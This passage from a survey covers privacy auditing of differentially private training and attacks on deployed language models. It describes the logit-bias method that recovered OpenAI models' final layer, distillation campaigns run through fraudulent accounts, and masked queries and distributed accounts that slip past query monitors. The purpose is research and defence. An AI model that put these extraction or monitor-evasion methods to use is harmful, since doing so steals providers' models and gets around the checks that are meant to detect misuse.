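Later work has tried to narrow such gaps. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing* describes a variant in which the auditor arranges the canaries in sets of K, includes one from each set at random in the training data, and guesses which one was included. With K = 10, a blind guess is right 10 per cent of the time. If ε = 1 for replacing one record with another, no attack can be right more than 23 per cent of the time on average. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) notes that auditors can also get a tighter result by using their guesses to estimate the Gaussian DP parameter μ instead of estimating ε directly.

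*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats the audit as a communication problem, in which each coin toss is a bit and training is a noisy channel through which the auditor tries to read it. This made it possible to work out when a single training run can be enough. The resulting audits gave tighter limits from fewer observations and detected violations when tested on faulty programs. *UniAud* (2025) reports that one-run audits are still much looser in the black-box setting, where the auditor sees only the finished model, and that they tend to lose power as the number of canaries grows. They could therefore understate the risk in deployments where outsiders cannot inspect the training.

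### Errors in the code

When an audit's lower limit exceeds the proved upper limit, there is an error somewhere, but comparing the limits does not identify it. In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues used an audit to show that a published implementation of private training did not meet its claimed guarantee, and the cause was an error in the code.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* presents Re:cord-play, a tool for locating such faults. It runs a program on one dataset and records every call to a function that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, but makes each of those functions return the recorded output. The tool checks that the inputs to the noise functions differ by no more than the sensitivity the program declares. Any other difference between the runs means that private data has leaked into a part of the program that should not depend on it.

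For example, a program might count its records, double the count, and add Laplace noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 1. On a dataset of three records the noise function receives 6, and on a neighbour with four it receives 8. These inputs differ by 2, so noise meant to give ε = 1 gives only the weaker guarantee of ε = 2. The theorem about Laplace noise and the noise function are both correct, so verifying the noise function would not have prevented the error.

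The tool found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. The real number may be higher, because the researchers stopped examining each implementation at its first bug. This kind of check needs only two runs and no attack, but it requires access to the code. It also tests only the pairs of datasets that the developer supplies, so, like an attack, it can find violations but can't rule them out.

### Shuffled batches

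The usual privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes that each record enters each batch independently with a fixed probability. Implementations often shuffle the dataset and split it into batches of equal size instead. In 2024 Lynn Chua and colleagues reported that some implementations shuffled the data but quoted the privacy guarantee for independent sampling.

The difference between independent sampling and shuffling is clearest without noise. Suppose a pass through the data has 100 steps and each record has a 1 per cent chance (q) of being in any given batch. Under independent sampling, a record has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never entering a batch and so leaving no trace in the model. An attacker who saw every step could therefore detect at most 63 per cent of members without any false positives. With shuffling, every record enters exactly one batch, and the same attacker could detect all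 of them. Noise makes this difference less clear-cut, but a proof that relies on the 37 per cent chance of omission does not apply to a program that shuffles.

Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai and colleagues then audited training with shuffled batches and found models that leaked more than their reported guarantees allowed. The theorem was correct and the code shuffled as its programmers intended, but the theorem did not apply to shuffled batches. The formula by Ertan and van Dijk fits this code more closely because it covers training that uses each record once per pass.

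### Dividing by the batch size

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) identified another mismatch between the standard proof and many implementations. The proof covers the noisy sum of the clipped gradients. Many programs then divide this sum by the expected batch size, which is N·q for N records, or by the actual batch size. If neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, N depends on the data, so the division is not harmless post-processing. One more record raises the divisor to (N + 1)·q, which slightly reduces the noise in the update.

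The scale of the noise differs by 20 per cent between datasets of four and five records. The noise on one parameter would hardly reveal this difference, but every parameter gets its own noise, and an observer can estimate the scale from n noise values with a relative error of about 1/√(2n). Two of the models that Wang, Cui and colleagues examined had 26,010 parameters, which gives an error of 0.44 per cent, so the observer can tell the datasets apart almost every time.

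Their audit used datasets of these sizes. It ran single training steps of four published methods on records from three standard image datasets, with 10,000 trials for each result. All four methods leaked more than the standard guarantee allows. For three of them, the researchers rebuilt the training step on a version of Opacus, Meta's library for private training, that matched the published descriptions. The audit did not cover complete training runs or large datasets, because the computation required grows too quickly.

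For large datasets the evidence is theoretical. Without rounding, adding one record to 60,000 changes the noise by only 0.0017 per cent, which is very hard to detect in one step. Recent versions of Opacus round the expected batch size down to a whole number, so with q = 0.005 they divide by 300 for 60,000 records and by 299 for 59,999, and the noise differs by 0.33 per cent. The other two models had about 1.5 million parameters, enough to estimate the scale of the noise to within 0.06 per cent if the gradients are small compared with the noise. Adding a record to 60,000 leaves the divisor at 300, so the guarantee weakens only at certain dataset sizes, but DP has to hold at all of them.

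*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* reported more reassuring results from an earlier audit of Opacus. On small datasets, the audit found an ε of about 2.5 where the library reported 1.2, but it found no such gap on large ones. Wang, Cui and colleagues attribute the reassuring results to the small number of output values in that audit.

Here too, the proof did not match the code. The theorem about the noisy sum still holds, and the code divides as described, but the proof leaves out the division. Dividing by a constant chosen independently of the data would avoid the problem. Dividing by N·q is also harmless if neighbouring datasets always have the same size, though the noise must then be large enough to hide the replacement of a record.

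### Proving that a training run followed the rules

Most audits look for honest mistakes. A dishonest company could leave out the noise in some steps and still publish a small ε. Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, in *VeriDP* (2026), address this with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The system works as follows:

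1. Before training, the company publishes a *commitment* to its dataset, a short code that fixes the records without revealing them.
2. It also commits to a secret number. A public formula combines this number with the step number and the dataset's commitment to produce the seed for the noise.
3. At each step, the company proves that every record in the batch belongs to the committed dataset, that it calculated and clipped the gradients correctly, that the noise came from the seed, and that the new parameters follow from all this.
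4. Each proof also covers the one before it, so an outsider needs to check only the last.

Producing a proof takes far longer than checking it. For an image network with 11 million parameters, proving 20 batches took 86 minutes on one processor core. The final proof was 4 kilobytes, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. Proving took about 8.4 seconds per image, so one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take nearly five days. If proving time kept growing in proportion to the number of parameters and examples, proving VaultGemma's training would take more than a million years on one core.

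Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe the selection of batches as verifiable, but no step in their protocol proves that the company drew them at random. The company could put Anna's record in every batch, and an ε that relies on random sampling would be too low. The paper also states that the proof includes the privacy accounting, but its list of limitations states that the accounting is not certified, so an outsider should recalculate ε.

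The company can try many secret numbers before committing to the one that gives the most convenient noise. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by adding public randomness that nobody can predict. Their program also takes sines and cosines from a table of 256 angles. If it does not interpolate between them, each pair of noise values can point in only 256 directions, and an observer might be able to rule out a dataset, as with floating-point noise. The protocol as written adds noise of scale σC to the average gradient instead of the sum. This is far more noise than the usual calculation of ε assumes, which improves privacy but reduces accuracy.

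Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only that a program matches its description. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* points out that such a proof cannot show that the described algorithm satisfies the claimed ε. For example, a company could shuffle its batches, report the ε for independent sampling, and still pass every check in VeriDP.

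## What has been observed in deployed language models

Most of the attacks and audits described so far involve models that researchers trained for the purpose. Companies that sell access to language models usually keep the parameters and training data secret, and the models are far too large for today's solvers and proof assistants. A few formal results still apply to these models, including a short linear algebra argument that let researchers recover a layer of two commercial models.

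### The last layer

A language model scores its possible next tokens in two stages. Most of the network turns the prompt into a list of h numbers called the hidden state, where h is the model's *width*. A final matrix W then turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. For example, Meta's LLaMA 7B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

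Suppose a model has a width of two and a vocabulary of five. Its hidden state is a pair of numbers (a, b), and three prompts give these scores:

| Token | Score set by W | Prompt 1, state (3, 1) | Prompt 2, state (1, 2) | Prompt 3, state (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | a | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| no | b | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| maybe | a + b | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| never | 2a − b | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| always | a − b | 2 | −1 | 3 |

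An attacker who sees only the scores can work out that the third column is the first minus the second. Every other prompt also gives some combination of the first two columns, because all five scores depend on two numbers. The attacker therefore knows that the width is two.

The first two columns also reveal W up to a linear change, because together they equal W · G, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix made of the two hidden states. The attacker can never completely determine G, because a different W with a compensating change in the hidden states would give the same scores.

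In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) proved that a matrix Q whose columns are the scores from many prompts has at most h independent columns, where h is the width of the model's hidden states. This is because Q = W · H, where W is the model's final weight matrix and the columns of H are the hidden states. Q has exactly h independent columns if W and H both have rank h. Rounding errors make every new column look slightly independent, so the attack measures how much Q varies in each direction and looks for a sharp drop. On LLaMA 65B, the drop came within two of the true width, 8,192. On GPT-2 Small, it came at 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

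Commercial services did not return every score. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but let users add a bias of up to 100 to the scores of tokens they chose. If the service returned five tokens, an attacker could push any five to the top by giving them the same large bias, then calculate the differences between their scores. By including the same token in every query, the attacker could get all the other scores relative to it, four per query.

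"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports an attack that recovered the entire final weight matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. This revealed that their hidden widths were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. The attack also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200, and the paper estimates that recovering that model's full matrix would cost under $2,000. Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable too. Both companies later changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

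All these models are now old, and the attack recovered only a small part of each. In LLaMA 65B, the final matrix has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, about 0.4 per cent of the parameters. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) proves that an entire model can be learned efficiently if the table of probabilities linking every possible opening of a text to every possible continuation has low rank. The last layer of a commercial model limits the rank of its next-token scores, not of that table, so the theorem does not provide an attack on such models.

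### Differential privacy at scale

At least one released language model, Google's VaultGemma, was trained with differential privacy (DP). When released in 2025, the billion-parameter model was the largest open-weight language model trained from scratch with a DP guarantee. In September 2026, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* still used it to study private training.

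VaultGemma's guarantee (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several sequences, which weakens the guarantee for the document as a whole. A book of 130,000 tokens would fill about 127 sequences, raising the guarantee's ε to about 254 and leaving the author with essentially no protection.

VaultGemma's δ is also high for so much data. The training mixture had 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. Multiplying the number of sequences by δ gives 1.4, but the result should be far below 1. Taken alone, the reported (ε, δ) pair would permit a procedure that published one or two sequences in full. DP-SGD does not do this, because it adds noise at every step. The same analysis would also give a somewhat larger ε at a much smaller δ, but Google reported only the one pair.

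Google's training of VaultGemma avoided two of the mismatches that auditors have found elsewhere. According to *VaultGemma*, Google drew batches almost independently instead of shuffling the data, and used a privacy calculation designed for that procedure. It also defined neighbouring datasets as differing by one record replaced with a blank, so both have the same size and dividing by the expected batch size reveals nothing.

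Private training seems to have reduced VaultGemma's factual knowledge more than its other abilities. VaultGemma scored 46 per cent on SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, against 49 per cent for the non-private Gemma 3 model of similar size, but its TriviaQA score was less than a third of Gemma 3's. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* measured the share of factual claims in each model's writing that were correct. On science topics, the averages were 39.5 per cent for VaultGemma, 50.4 for Gemma 3 and 39.1 for the much older GPT-2. This kind of loss is expected because DP limits what a model can learn from any one record, and many facts appear in only a few. But VaultGemma also used an older architecture and training recipe than Gemma 3, so DP may not account for the whole gap.

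A company can avoid much of this difficulty by pre-training normally and using DP only for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a model to a task. The privacy guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. Google's researchers warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the model may have memorised personal details during pre-training.

### Proving that a text was in the training data

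Authors and publishers who sue AI companies often need to show that a model was trained on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that using membership inference to show this is statistically unsound.

Suppose a newspaper runs an attack to test whether a language model trained on one of its articles, and gets a score of 0.9. To interpret the score, a court needs the false positive rate, which is how often the attack would score that high if the model had not trained on the article. The score would be strong evidence if that rate were one in a thousand, but weak evidence if it were one in three. Measuring the rate directly would require training the same model many times without the article. The newspaper can't do this because it doesn't know what else was in the training data and couldn't afford the training.

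A study could instead test the attack on articles published after the model's training ended, which cannot be in the training data. But newer articles mention new people and events, and an attack might recognise those without detecting membership. The hospital game has the same problem, since an attacker could succeed by telling hospitals apart.

Testing on similar articles from the same period can also produce false positives. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often classify non-members as members if they closely resemble a real member. They describe a court case in which an auditor presents a successful attack, and the accused company discredits it by showing how often it misclassifies these similar non-members. If several newspapers reported the same speech, a high score might show only that the model had trained on one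 of the reports.

Researchers can measure false positives in experiments because they know which records they trained on. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, found that most earlier attacks performed poorly when they could make at most one false accusation per thousand non-members. A 2026 review by Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, adds that the share of accusations that are correct also depends on how common members are:

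precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

where p is the share of candidates who are members. With p at 10 per cent, a precision of 95 per cent requires a TPR at least 171 times the FPR. None of the attacks they reviewed met this and all their other conditions for a realistic threat. They reviewed attacks on classifiers, but they also cite studies in which attacks on large models trained on very large datasets did barely better than guessing.

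Precision can also mislead a court by making an attack look more reliable than it is. If nine in ten web pages of some kind were in the training data, an attack that labelled every such page a "member" without using the model would have a precision of 90 per cent. Its false positive rate would be 100 per cent, which shows that its results are worthless as evidence.

Zhang and colleagues propose three sound alternatives:

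- **Canaries.** Before publishing an article, the newspaper writes 1,000 versions of an unimportant sentence, picks one at random and prints only that one. Later it checks which version the model finds most probable. If the model never saw the article, the printed version comes top with a probability of one in 1,000, however the model works.
- **Watermarks.** The owner spreads a random pattern over many texts and later tests the model for it. The random choice again determines the false positive rate.
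- **Extraction.** The owner gets the model to reproduce a long passage that it would be extremely unlikely to produce by chance.

Extraction is the only way to show that a model trained on a text that its author published without any preparation. The model may have learned the passage from a quotation or a pirated copy, so the output does not show where the developer got it. Extraction also works only for text that the model memorised, so a model that cannot reproduce an article may still have trained on it. Google found that newer versions of its non-private Gemma models reproduced training passages less often than older ones.

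### Distillation

A rival can copy much of what a language model does without recovering any of its parameters. In *distillation*, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model, the student, to imitate them. Distillation aims only for *accuracy* on some set of tasks, so the student can have a different architecture and word its answers differently. Exact extraction has a stricter goal, a match on every input, which Carlini and colleagues call *fidelity*.

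Distillation therefore needs far fewer queries than the label-only attack described earlier, which took 5.3 billion to extract a very small network. By contrast, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in November 2024 that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, takes this example from a review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Qwen was already capable, so the answers only had to add a skill. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still takes computing power.

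On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the allegations against each company. For example, Moonshot allegedly collected millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and Z.AI allegedly collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build their models. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique (Intelligence Community News, *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*), but objected to unauthorised access that broke the American companies' terms of use.

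China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States. Chen and Li (2026) complain in the state-run Global Times that the agencies provided no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The Foreign Ministry also rejected the accusations but did not address those against individual companies, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

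In July, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies distilled American models at all, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Yet a 2025 paper by Alibaba researchers describes using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Such papers establish that distillation happened, but not that it happened on the scale alleged or through fraudulent accounts.

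How much distillation contributed to Chinese models is also disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. To settle this, someone would have to train the same Chinese models without outputs from American models.

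A provider's logs can show that someone collected answers, but not what they did with them. One way to link a suspect model to those answers is to embed a hidden signal in them and test the model for it. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) classes this as a provenance defence. If the provider chooses the signal at random, it can know the false positive rate in advance, as with the newspaper's canaries.

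### What queries alone can reveal

Providers prefer to stop distillation while it is happening. Many proposed defences monitor a client's queries for suspicious patterns, but theoretical results show that such detection cannot work for some kinds of model.

The argument starts from a method that Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, devised for learning from queries that an observer cannot interpret. Suppose a secret model takes four bits and returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain positions are 1. The positions that matter are the first and third, but the attacker doesn't know this. Asking about 1000 would reveal whether the first bit matters, and would also reveal to a monitor what the attacker is doing. The attacker can disguise the query as follows:

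1. Ask about some random inputs. Suppose they include 0110 and 1101, and the model returns 1 for both.
2. Add these two inputs bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The sum, 1011, is the mask.
3. Add the mask to 1000 and send the result, 0011. The model returns 1.
4. For this kind of model, the answer to a sum of inputs is the sum of the answers. The answer for 1000 is therefore 1 + 1 + 1, which is 1 under the same rule, so the first bit matters.

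With four bits, a monitor could easily work out which inputs went into the mask. The real method uses many more bits and flips a few of them at random in each mask. Undoing the mask is then the *learning parity with noise* problem, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The flipped bits make some answers wrong, but the attacker can repeat the query with new masks and take the majority answer. Canetti and Karchmer extended the method to decision trees.

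In 2023 Ari Karchmer used this to prove a limit on all defences that judge clients by the distribution of their queries. Suppose such a defence runs efficiently and lets honest clients use the model freely, including clients who send random inputs. It must then let disguised queries through too, because any efficient program that could tell them from random inputs could be used to solve the noisy parity problem. If that problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient defence of this kind can protect every model that a reasonably small decision tree can compute.

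The theorem applies to small decision trees whose honest users send random strings of bits. Neither condition holds for a chatbot, so the theorem doesn't show that monitoring one is useless. It also doesn't cover other defences, such as checking customers' identities or altering the answers.

Experiments with real conversations give a better idea of what monitoring can do. Attackers can spread their queries over many accounts so that no single account looks unusual. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied whether a provider could detect such a campaign from the queries alone if payment and network details did not link the accounts.

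Khilar tested a monitor on public chatbot logs, replacing 50 of each week's accounts with simulated attackers. The monitor looked for groups of accounts whose topics departed from the previous month's in the same direction, and compared them with the most closely coordinated groups of ordinary users in past weeks. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. When the attackers mixed in ordinary prompts, the best version caught them in 50 to 96 per cent of weeks, depending on the campaign.

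Avoiding detection made distillation less effective. Khilar trained a small student model on the answers from each campaign, and the campaigns that evaded every detector improved the student at most 42 per cent as much as a detectable campaign did.

However, attackers made up 14 to 50 per cent of the accounts in these tests, a far higher share than a large provider would face. When they made up 2.5 per cent or less, no detector was effective at a low false-alarm rate. The monitor also could not tell distillation from legitimate testing. It raised an alarm in about 80 per cent of weeks when a group of ordinary accounts worked through a standard set of maths questions.

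Some false alarms are unavoidable. Suppose that in 5 per cent of weeks, a group of real users behaves exactly like the attackers. A monitor that catches the attackers half the time will also flag those users half the time, causing false alarms in 2.5 per cent of weeks. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent, it can catch the attackers at most 20 per cent of the time. In general, if α is the permitted rate of false alarms and π is the share of weeks in which such a group appears, the detection rate is at most α/π. The hardest case to detect is a service that passes on real customers' requests and keeps the answers for training, because its queries may be indistinguishable from ordinary use.

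Monitoring did much better when the provider already knew some of a campaign's accounts. In tests, Khilar gave the method the campaign's size and 30 per cent of its accounts, which a provider might identify from payment records. The method then found 96 to 100 per cent of all the campaign's accounts.
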